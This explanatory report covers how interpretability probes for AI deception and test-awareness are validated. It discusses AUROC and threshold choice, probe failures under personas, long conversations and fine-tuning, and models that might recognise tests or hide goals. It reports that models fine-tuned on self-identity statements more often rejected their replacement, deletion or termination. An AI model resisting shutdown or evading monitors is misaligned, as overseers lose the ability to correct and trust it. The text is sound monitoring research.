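# Prompts or models: what an interpretability probe must be tested on before it supports a claim about one AI model

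## What does a probe measure, and what can it be used to claim?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a larger model's internal activations as input and scores them for some property, such as whether the answer the model is writing is a lie. Probes belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted simple classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. Language researchers then trained probes to identify parts of speech and other grammatical properties. Safety researchers now train them to flag deception, harmful requests and signs that a model has recognised a test.

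*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company now runs such probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. They might also detect deception that isn't evident in the text of an answer.

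Most tests of probes use thousands of prompts but only a handful of models. A developer deciding whether to release a model is concerned with that one model. How relevant the tests are to that decision depends on what the probe is supposed to show.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The length of this list differs between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) covers openly downloadable models including Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096.

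A linear probe has one weight for every number in the list, plus a constant. Its score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b

where x is the activation, w the weight vector, b the constant and d the length of the list. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe takes activations from one layer near the middle of the model, averages the weighted sum over all tokens and adds the constant. If the result exceeds a threshold, the probe raises a flag. Training consists of collecting texts with known labels, running them through the model, and adjusting w and b until texts with the property score high and the others low.

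Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the probe had weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a constant of 1. A response whose average activation is (1.5, 1, 2) scores 3 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. One whose average is (0, 1, 2) scores 0 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. With a threshold of 3.5, the probe flags the first response but not the second.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Now let the same probe score 110 responses, of which 10 are deceptive and 100 honest. The numbers are invented.

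| Score | Deceptive responses | Honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 |

The most common summary of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random deceptive response scores above a random honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here, pairing each of the 10 deceptive responses with each of the 100 honest ones gives 1,000 pairs. The three deceptive responses at score 6 each score above 99 honest ones, the five at score 4 above 95, and the two at score 2 above 90. The deceptive response therefore scores higher in 297 + 475 + 180 = 952 of the 1,000 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.952.

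A working monitor needs a threshold, which AUROC does not involve. With a threshold of 3.5, the probe flags 8 of the 10 deceptive responses, a true positive rate of 80%, and 5 of the 100 honest ones, a false positive rate of 5%. This pair of rates is the probe's operating point. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, here (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5%. Plain accuracy would make a useless probe look good here because most of the responses are honest. A probe that never flagged anything would be right on 100 of the 110 responses, or 91%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

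An operator monitoring millions of conversations may tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest responses. To meet that limit, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 5.5, where the probe flags 3 of the 10 deceptive responses. The probe therefore has a true positive rate of 30% at a 1% false positive rate, even though its AUROC is 0.952.

Real probes show gaps this wide. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false statements in the reports of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the runs that contained a falsehood. It caught 56.8% when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and all of them at 5%. Only 37 runs contained a falsehood, so these percentages rest on few cases. By contrast, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai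 and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, caught 95–99% of one model's deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate on unrelated chat.

The threshold is also estimated from data and can be wrong. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, built monitors to predict whether an agent would obey an instruction that an attacker had planted in its tool results. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two others had thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate, but their rates on the test data were 18.7% and 20.0%.

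Gao also calculates the minimum number of harmless cases needed to set a threshold. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases and wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it. Then 0.95 to the power m must be no more than 0.05, which requires 59 cases. A 1% limit requires 299.

A probe's false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. If the rate is 5% per step, a harmless task with ten independent steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Even with thousands of scored steps, measuring the false alarm rate per task requires grouping the results by task.

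All of these figures measure agreement with labels, and for deception the labels are a weak point. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Even when a probe agrees well with the labels, the model may not use the information the probe finds, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in the review *Probing Classifiers*. The review also describes probing performance as a function of four things: the probe, the data used to train and test it, the model under study, and that model's training data. Testing on more prompts adds to the probe's data but does not change the model under study.

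### A trained probe and a probing recipe

The word "probe" can mean a trained probe, which is a particular list of weights with its constant and threshold, or the procedure that produced it. This report calls the procedure a probing recipe. A recipe specifies which texts to collect, how to label them, which layer to use, how to train the probe and where to put the threshold.

A trained probe ordinarily works only on the model it was trained on. A probe with 2,048 weights cannot be applied to an activation of 4,096 numbers. Matching lengths would not help much, as Bakker and Louizos point out, because two models can use different coordinates for the same information. Alain and Bengio had earlier noted that even training the same network twice may give its neurons entirely different roles. Researchers can, however, rerun the training procedure on any model whose activations they can access,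 and each rerun produces a new probe with its own error rates.

Bakker and Louizos found a partial solution to this. They described each text by its angular distance from each of 300 or 600 fixed reference texts, measured inside whichever model was processing it. Every model then has the same coordinates, one per reference text, so a probe trained on one model can be applied to another without new labels. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that probes had on their own model. The loss varied, and on one set of trivia questions AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

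A recipe has to specify the exact prompts used to build the probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a study of deception probes, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attributed 70.6% of the variance in performance to the choice of prompt used in training. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, using 36 prompt wordings on four sizes of the same model. The score rose with model size for 21 wordings and fell for the other 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Two teams that use different prompts with an otherwise identical method may therefore be testing different recipes.

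A few more terms are needed, mostly for the ways in which one model gives rise to another:

- A checkpoint is one saved state of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.
- Fine-tuning, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) define it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, means adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data.
- A base model is the model from which developers made a fine-tuned one. (Elsewhere the term often means a model fresh from its initial training.)
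- A LoRA adapter is a set of small trainable matrices that developers add to a model's layers while leaving the original weights frozen. The method comes from *LoRA* (2021) and makes fine-tuning much cheaper.
- Quantisation means storing a model's numbers at lower precision, so that it needs less memory.
- A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, such as lying about a secret, so that they can test detectors on it.

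Fine-tuned and quantised versions usually keep the shape of the base model, so a probe's old weight vector still produces a score on them. Experiments are needed to show whether that score still means the same thing. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests this with frozen probes, which are trained on a base model and left unchanged when the model is updated.

### Three levels of claim

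People use probe results to support three kinds of claims. Each kind has its own unit of validation, which is the thing that must be repeated independently to strengthen the evidence.

A response-level claim is about one output, such as "this answer is a lie". Each repeat of the test uses another response with a known label from the same subject model, the model being judged. These responses must be new, but in one public benchmark for predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the test set also appeared in the training set. It should also be clear which model's activations the probe scored. Zhang and colleagues took transcripts written by Gemini agents and replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get activations. Their result supports the claim that GLM's activations can help find falsehoods in a transcript, but it is not evidence about what happened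 inside Gemini.

A model-level claim is about a model as a whole, for example "this model underperforms on purpose". Even if it draws on thousands of scores, it is a single verdict that is either right or wrong. To learn how often such verdicts are right, researchers have to apply the same procedure to other models whose true state they know, some with the trait and some without. They mostly use model organisms, because nobody can confirm the hidden aims of an ordinary model.

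Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned "honest" and "dishonest" LoRA versions of five base models, training the first on correct answers and the second on plausible but wrong ones. For four of the five models, linear probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly within the first few layers. A control experiment also showed that LoRA training leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the training data contain. In this case, that trace was largely separable from the honesty signal, but researchers who compared dishonest LoRA versions with untouched base models could easily mistake a detector of fine-tuning for a detector of dishonesty. The main test held out responses but never a whole version, so its near-perfect results show only that the probes could classify new responses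 from versions they were trained on.

A method-level claim is that a procedure gives a working probe on models we have not yet tried. Each trial of that claim is a run of the entire procedure on a new model, with nothing adjusted after the results come in. Bakker and Louizos tested their transferable probes this way. Each model in a pool of six, or four for mathematics problems, served in turn as the target, and probes trained on the other models were tested on it. This gave six trials, or four for mathematics, regardless of how many questions each model answered.

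Some uses of a probe need evidence at only one of the three levels. For example, a company might train a probe on the checkpoint it has deployed, only to flag suspect answers from that checkpoint for human review. This use rests on a response-level claim, which the company can test on responses. That test does not by itself support claims about the next model or about the deployed model as a whole.

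Suppose a team tests a probe on 2,000 new responses from one model, half of them deceptive, and the probe catches 900 of the 1,000 deceptive responses. If the responses are independent of one another, the true positive rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The margin applies to further responses of the same kind from the same model. Testing another 2,000 of these responses would shrink it to about 1.3 points, but the team would still have tested the probe on only one model.

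## Which individual does a safety decision concern?

A company that has tested "the model" may have tested a file of weights, a chat service built on that file, or one version of a product that has used several files in turn under the same name. The same question can produce different activations in each of these, so a probe result for one may not hold for another.

| Candidate | What changes in the activations | Decisions about it |
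|---|---|---|
| A single run (the model working through one conversation) | The context grows with each token, so activations shift while the weights stay fixed | Stopping an agent; investigating an incident |
| A set of weights, wherever it runs | Almost nothing if the text is the same, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines | Publishing weights for download |
| A checkpoint | Further training moves the weights, so the same text gives different activations at the next checkpoint | Choosing which checkpoint to release; letting staff use an early one |
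| A quantised copy | Rounding the weights disturbs every activation a little | Moving a service to a cheaper copy |
| A fine-tuned copy | Extra training shifts the activations, sometimes in one consistent direction | Approving a customised version |
| A persona | A prompt or further training makes the model play another character | Approving a role; judging how far a jailbreak matters |
| A line of successive versions | Each version has its own weights, and one trained from scratch has its own coordinates | Allowing updates without a new review |
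| A deployed system | The system prompt, tool results and retrieved documents join the text that the model reads | Launching a product; adding a tool; giving staff access |

### How far activations move when the weights stay fixed

A probe's scores can reverse even within a single run. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day", the classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data to make the classifier robust to such prompts.

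The improved classifier still reversed in longer role-play. During a conversation about the model's own consciousness, its scores flipped for questions on that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. Replaying a conversation that Gemma had not written had a similar effect. A probe that passes a test on short prompts may therefore fail late in a long conversation, and only on the subject under discussion.

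Moving a conversation to another server matters much less. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the new server usually rebuilds the model's stored internal state by processing the transcript again. With the same weights, the result is almost identical. Some services also switch models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. The new model then has to build its own internal state from the transcript, and a probe trained on the old model can't simply be reused on the new one.

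A persona is a stable character that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant that companies train it to play by default. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks a model would choose. They then used it on Gemma-3-27B to score 500 pairs of tasks, each with a harmful and a harmless task on the same topic. The harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher on average when the model played the default assistant, but the harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher when a prompt told it to play an evil character. The weights and the probe were the same in both tests. Low scores for harmful tasks under the assistant persona are therefore weak evidence of what the model would prefer under a different prompt. Gilg and colleagues consider this a potential failure mode for safety probes in general.

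Fine-tuning does alter the weights, and its effect on a probe can be surprisingly simple. As Beckmann and Butlin note, it can act like adding a fixed vector to the activations each time the model runs. Suppose it adds a vector v to every activation x at the layer the probe reads. Writing w · x for the weighted sum, the new score is

w · (x + v) + b = (w · x + b) + w · v

so every score moves by the same amount, w · v. Take the earlier invented probe, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a threshold of 3.5, and let v be (1, 0, 2). All scores then rise by 3. The ranking of the 110 responses doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.952. But the lowest score is now 4, and the probe flags every response. Real fine-tuning rarely has so regular an effect, but the example shows why an unchanged AUROC is not enough to clear a frozen probe for use on a fine-tuned copy.

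### Six framings of an AI self

Writers on AI identity have drawn up a similar list of candidates when asking what a model's "I" refers to. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six framings, which *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) lists as weights, instance (a single run), collective (all the running instances together), lineage (a line of versions), character (a persona) and scaffolded system (a model together with its prompt and tools).

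None of the six framings is specific to quantised or fine-tuned copies, and they differ on whether such a copy is the same individual as the original. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) set out when each kind of self survives. If the self is the weights, any change to their values produces a different individual, but if it is the lineage, a fine-tuned copy is another member of the same individual. Deleting a checkpoint destroys a self defined as the weights but only removes one member from a self defined as the lineage.

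Philosophers also disagree about what persists through a conversation. In Beckmann and Butlin's account, David Chalmers favours the "thread", which continues even when a different model takes over. Beckmann and Butlin object that the change of model replaces all the internal states, so the conversation contains one mind after another. They also take seriously two views that use personas to set the individual's boundaries. Jonathan Birch denies that any individual lasts from one step of the conversation to the next, because little more than the transcript connects the steps. Loi distinguishes character from whatever has it, since two models can show the same character and character can change within one conversation.

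Most of these accounts are about what counts as a mind or a conversation partner, but a release decision doesn't require either. Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate partly because its behavior varies so much across contexts. A developer about to publish weights has to consider all of those contexts, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose the prompt, the persona and the tools. The weights are therefore the right individual for that decision, whether or not they amount to a mind.

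Asking the model won't settle the matter either, since training can change its answer. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five openly downloadable models on statements about what "I" refers to, none of which expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete them. Those that learned to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject its termination. This complicates any claim about what a model believes about itself, including whether it believes it has a certain goal.

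### Identity under the EU AI Act

Regulators have to answer this question. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. These rules will apply from late 2027 or 2028. Under *Recital 128*, a changed system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment if the change may affect its compliance or if its intended purpose changes. Systems that keep learning after sale are exempt if the provider planned for the changes and assessed them in advance.

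Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, points out that this rule covers only identity over time. For high-risk systems that aren't part of an already regulated product, the Act has no test of identity at a time, that is, of whether two systems on the market today are the same. An authority that found a fault in one system would need such a test to decide, for example, whether to withdraw another that a reseller offers under a different name.

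Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same at a given time if they have the same function, the same list of commitments (such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, each with its own measure) and the same overall level of performance on those commitments. One system remains the same over time if all three stay the same. Test results can carry over from one system to the other only if all three match, and the auditor records which results carry over and for how long.

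One of Ferrario's cases is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. On Ferrario's test, it has become a different system unless the provider had planned for the changes and the overall level of performance did not fall. In another case, a vendor offers two airports face-recognition systems built on the same open-source models, one faster and more expensive. If speed is among the commitments for both, they are the same system only if their overall levels of performance match.

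Ferrario's test suits evidence about behaviour better than evidence from probes. A provider could replace all the weights and still match the old system's function, commitments and performance. Under the test, the old evidence would still apply, although a probe trained on the old weights might no longer work. The provider could address this by adding the probe's error rates to the list of commitments and measuring them again after each change.

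Changes outside the model can also matter. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, distinguishes changes to the model, to the surrounding system (such as tools and prompts), to safeguards, and to human oversight. In one of its examples, a hospital has one system that estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another that uses the estimate to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. An update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even if the second hasn't changed. Similarly, a probe on an agent that receives text from another company's model could become less reliable when that company updates its model, because the agent then reads different text and its activations change.

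For general-purpose models, the unit is closer to a line of versions. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider does to a model after the main training run starts is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that limit. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less compute quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. A model and its fine-tuned version can therefore be the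 same model in law but still need separate probe tests.

These rules can apply even to a model that stays inside the company, because the Commission's guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others. A decision about internal use may concern an earlier checkpoint than the release decision, with more powerful tools and fewer filters, so it needs separate tests.

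### The weak hope and the strong hope

The amount of evidence a decision needs depends on what the probe has to establish. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describe two standards for lie detectors in *Did you lie?* (2026).

Under the weak hope, a detector is one audit tool among several. It can be useful even if it picks up something that merely tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. A moderate signal is enough, because auditors can follow it up with other methods.

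The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, even if the model is dishonest. Cooney and colleagues give the example that, with at least 95% probability, model M does not believe it has goal G. A developer could use such a claim in a safety argument for release. The claim does not rule out that M has the goal, because a model might pursue a goal without being aware of it. Cooney and colleagues still focus on this standard because the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals to follow a coherent plan across many conversations without being caught. After their own experiments, they judged the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

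They also sketch the argument that a claim of this kind would need. One team builds models with hidden beliefs, another tries to detect them, and the contest yields an estimate of how often the detector misses. Further assumptions then connect this estimate to the real model. Cooney and colleagues identify three weak points:

- The first team has to prove that its models hold the beliefs, which is already a form of lie detection, so the contest may leave out the hardest cases.
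- A capable model might recognise the test and lie in a more obvious way than it would in real use.
- The first team has far fewer resources than a leading developer, so its models may be easier to catch than one that emerges from full-scale training.

An example with invented numbers shows what kind of miss rate the argument requires. In it, 20 of 100 models like M believe they have goal G. A detector catches 16 of those 20 and correctly clears 72 of the other 80. Of the 76 models it clears, 4 (5.3%) have the belief, so a clean result for M would fall just short of the 95% standard. If only 4 of the 100 models had held the belief, the claim would have met the standard before anyone ran the detector.

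The 80% catch rate in this example is a share of models. A probe that catches 80% of the deceptive responses from one model may have a very different catch rate across models, because whatever hides the belief in one model may affect all of its responses.

The individual that a safety decision concerns therefore determines what counts as one test case. To decide whether to stop a run, a team needs to test the probe on other runs of the same system in which it knows what happened. For a decision about personas, 500 pairs of tasks under one evil prompt still cover only one evil persona. A claim about hidden beliefs in a set of weights concerns a model, so the probe needs to be tested on other models whose beliefs are known. A company that wants to approve a line of future versions in advance needs to know how well its procedure has worked across updates, preferably in several lines.

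A release decision concerns only one set of weights. Testing that set thoroughly is enough when the team can label individual responses as true or false, but not when it is looking for a hidden goal, because it has no confirmed label for whether the model has one.

### From public weights to a quantised deployment

One model name can refer to different individuals. Cooney and colleagues call their model GLM 5.1 in their discussion, after the openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but their results list GLM-5.1-FP8, a quantised version that stores weights as eight-bit numbers. They trained a probe on this version's activations as it answered whether it had just lied. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, some of them given under prompts that encouraged lying.

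Suppose a company wants to use this probe on the original, higher-precision weights, where nobody has tested it. The company can test it by running the same questions through both the original and the lower-precision copy and comparing the error rates at the same threshold. More prompts do help here, because the question is about two particular sets of weights and the company has both.

Suppose the company runs the quantised copy after all, as an assistant that ranks job applicants. Cooney and colleagues tested these same weights, but the model now reads CVs and a long system prompt instead of trivia questions. The company needs labelled responses from the assistant itself, taken from many separate conversations, and may have to set a new threshold.

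Under the law, by contrast, quantising the model would not make the company the provider of a new general-purpose model, because it uses far less than a third of the original training compute. But the company would become the provider of a high-risk system if it turned the model into a tool for ranking applicants, even without changing any weights. CERRE discusses a nearly identical case, in which the new purpose triggers the obligations.

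If the company also wants to claim that the assistant does not believe it has some hidden goal, it needs to know the probe's miss rate for such beliefs, which none of these tests will measure. The original weights, the quantised copy and the assistant all come from one training run, so any hidden belief in the first has probably passed to the other two, and the probe could miss it in all three for the same reason. Testing all three would show only whether the probe's results are consistent within this family.

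## How did law and brain science move from groups of people to one person?

Courts faced a version of the developer's problem long before probes existed, because scientists mostly study groups of people and a trial is about one person. For example, research can show that benzene causes leukaemia, but a jury has to decide whether benzene caused a particular plaintiff's leukaemia. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, call this the group-to-individual problem, or G2i.

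### Framework and diagnostic evidence

Faigman and colleagues divide expert testimony into two types. Framework evidence describes what holds in general, such as the conditions that make eyewitnesses less accurate. Diagnostic evidence concerns whether a particular case is an instance of the general finding, such as whether a particular eyewitness picked out the wrong person. Diagnostic evidence is worthless without a valid framework, because a case can't be an instance of a phenomenon that doesn't exist. Even with a valid framework, experts may be unable to diagnose a single case.

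Psychologists have strong evidence that eyewitnesses identify a culprit less accurately if they were looking at a weapon or if the culprit is of another race. Yet almost all of them agree that this research can't show whether a particular identification was correct, or even how likely it was to be correct. Courts have responded inconsistently. A federal court in Alabama let an expert explain the research but not discuss the witnesses in the case. A North Carolina court upheld the exclusion of an expert partly because the expert had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the crime scene.

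Brain research has the same gap. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017) gives the example that psychopaths might, on average, have more abnormalities in a brain region called the amygdala. Many psychopaths still have a normal amygdala, and many other people have an abnormal one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 1,000 people are psychopaths, and that 30% of psychopaths and 10% of everyone else have the abnormality. Then 3 psychopaths and 99 other people have it, so someone with the abnormality has only about a 3% chance of being a psychopath, even though it is three times as common among psychopaths.

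Faigman and colleagues argue that judges should test the two types of evidence separately. For framework evidence, a judge can ask whether studies with different methods reach the same answer, and whether those studies apply to the question in dispute. One court rejected research on compulsive gambling because the defendant was charged with fraud, and the research had not shown a link between gambling disorders and other crimes.

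Diagnostic evidence needs feedback on whether the expert's past verdicts were right. Fingerprint examiners can get it from proficiency tests, in which the organisers know whose prints they are. A psychiatrist who testifies that a defendant was insane can't get it, because there is no independent standard of insanity to compare the verdict with. If a court believes a prediction of violence and detains the person, nobody finds out whether the prediction was correct.

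All three situations arise with probes. Researchers can check a probe's results on false answers to trivia questions much as they check a fingerprint examiner's conclusions. When they use a probe to look for a hidden goal in an ordinary model, they have no confirmed answer to compare its result with. A developer who shelves a model because a probe flagged it may never learn whether the model would have caused harm.

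Even a good diagnostic instrument usually produces a statement about a group. Faigman and colleagues cite software called Classification of Violence Risk. A typical output is that 26% of people with the same score as the patient will commit a violent act in the next several months, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 32%. By the usual formula for a proportion, an interval that narrow requires about 200 people with that score. A comparable statement about hidden goals would require a similar number of independent models with the same probe score, and researchers would need to know each model's goals already.

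### From average brains to individual liars

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. Researchers began publishing fMRI studies of lying in 2001. The US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) counts thirteen such studies up to 2008, with between 5 and 31 participants each. In only three did researchers try to tell lies from truth within an individual. The others averaged over the group, and an average increase in a region's activity across twelve people could come from all twelve or only a few.

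Two groups of researchers tried to detect lies in individuals, and two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, set out to sell their methods. Kozel and colleagues published the experiment behind the Cephos method in 2005, and Simpson (2008) describes it in *Functional MRI Lie Detection*. Thirty volunteers each took either a watch or a ring in a staged theft. In the scanner, they answered 80 questions, lying about the theft and telling the truth about everything else. They expected an extra $50 if an observer couldn't tell when they were lying.

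Kozel and colleagues used the group's data to find three brain regions that were more active during lies. They then pooled each person's activity in those regions across all their answers, and correctly identified the stolen object for 28 of the 30 people (93%). This was not an independent test, because the regions had been chosen using data from the same 30 people. The researchers next scanned 31 new people and were right about 28 of them (90%).

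The result for the new people is evidence about individuals, but the sample size is 31, no matter how many questions each person answered. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 98%, compared with 50% for guessing between two objects. Everyone in the experiment had taken something and lied about it, so the 90% figure does not measure how often the method would accuse an innocent person.

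The No Lie MRI method comes from *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods* (Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues, 2005). The researchers gave 22 male undergraduates two playing cards and $20, and told them to deny having one card and admit having the other. The students believed they could keep the money only if they hid the first card. Each student gave 24 lies and 24 true answers, which produced 1,056 brain images in all. The researchers divided the brain into 560 cubes, averaged the activity in each, and trained a non-linear classifier on the averages.

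The classifier distinguished 99% of true and false responses, according to the abstract, but that figure measures how well it fitted the images it was trained on. Davatzikos and colleagues also tested it on held-out images and, separately, on people whose images were all excluded from training.

| Experiment | Data used for the score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kozel and colleagues | The 30 people used to find the regions | 93% |
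| Kozel and colleagues | 31 new people | 90% |
| Davatzikos and colleagues | The images used for training | 99.3% |
| Davatzikos and colleagues | New images, mostly or entirely from people whose other images were in the training data | 87.9% |
| Davatzikos and colleagues | Both averaged images of a person left out of training | 88.6% |

In the test on new images, the researchers trained the classifier on a random 99% of the images and tested it on the other 1%, repeating this 30 times. This measures how well the classifier labels new answers from people whose other answers it was trained on. In the other test, they averaged each student's lies into one image and true answers into another, then trained the classifier on 21 students and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for all 22 students, and the classifier labeled 39 of the 44 images correctly.

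The two scores are nearly equal, but classifying a new person may still be harder. Averaging 24 images removes much of the noise, which makes each case easier to classify and may have offset that difficulty. The experiment did not test single answers from new people, which are what an interrogator would want to judge. Davatzikos and colleagues warned that their method might do much worse with another scanner or experiment, and they did not conclude that a universal lie detector was possible.

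### The Semrau case

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged him with billing public health insurance for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. He argued that he had acted in good faith, and his lawyer asked Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, to test this claim with fMRI.

Laken scanned Semrau twice on one morning in December 2009. The result was "not deceptive" for questions about the billing codes but "deceptive" for questions about charges for a test of involuntary movements. Semrau said he had been very tired during the scan about those charges. Laken repeated it two weeks later with shorter questions, and the result was "not deceptive".

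Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges must check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. They consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs and whether scientists in the field accept it. The trial court excluded the scans, and a jury convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*. Judge Jane Stranch (2012) wrote in the court's opinion that no court in the country had previously ruled on whether such evidence was admissible in a criminal case.

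Part of the problem was that all the error rates came from laboratories, where volunteers lied on instruction about something they had just done and had little to lose. Semrau was answering questions about events from years earlier and faced prison. Stranch also doubted that anyone could measure the error rate for real lies, since often only the person in the scanner knows the truth.

The diagnosis also had problems. Semrau was 63, while the participants in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50. None of the studies seemed to have used a third scan to settle a disagreement between two others. The court worried that this practice could justify testing anyone repeatedly until they passed. If a method catches a liar in 80% of scans and the scans are independent, the liar has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three scans (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

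Laken discounted the "deceptive" result because of a statistical error. In one of the studies, the method had cleared only 6% of truthful people. Laken concluded that when someone who claims to be truthful fails the test, the result is accurate only 6% of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the government, told the court that this did not follow. Suppose 50 liars and 50 truthful people take the test, and it flags every liar. It would also flag 47 of the truthful people, so 50 of the 97 people flagged, or about 52%, would be lying. A failed test would then be almost no evidence either way, and it would certainly not show that Semrau was probably telling the truth.

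The appeals court also upheld the exclusion under a separate rule that lets judges keep out evidence more likely to mislead a jury than to help it. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so it couldn't propose questions or observe, and Semrau could have kept quiet about a bad result. The scans also did not address the dozens of separate charges the jury had to decide. Laken testified that they showed only whether Semrau was truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. The jury acquitted Semrau of most of the charges, and as Stranch points out, an overall result of "not deceptive" is compatible with guilt on a few.

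An appeals court reviews only whether the trial judge's decision was reasonable on the evidence presented, so the ruling did not establish that fMRI can never detect lies. But a 2016 brief, the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*, found that the scientific consensus had not changed since the case. It describes a 2011 experiment in which researchers detected deception with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 33% after they taught participants to make tiny finger or toe movements at certain moments. The brief also describes a 2008 study in which the brain responded to the object of the lie whether or not the person was lying about it. Earlier experiments may therefore have measured attention.

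### Variation within a person and between people

A general finding can also fail for an individual because a relationship that holds between people may not hold within any of them. People who exercise a lot tend to have a lower resting heart rate than people who don't, but each person's heart rate goes up during exercise. Someone who had only compared people might wrongly expect a person's heart to slow down during exercise.

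A process is ergodic if statistics taken across many people at one time match those taken from one person over a long time. This generally requires that everyone follows the same pattern and that the pattern doesn't change over time. MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology* explains that researchers can then generalise from the population to the individual and back. Both generalisations are risky if the process isn't ergodic.

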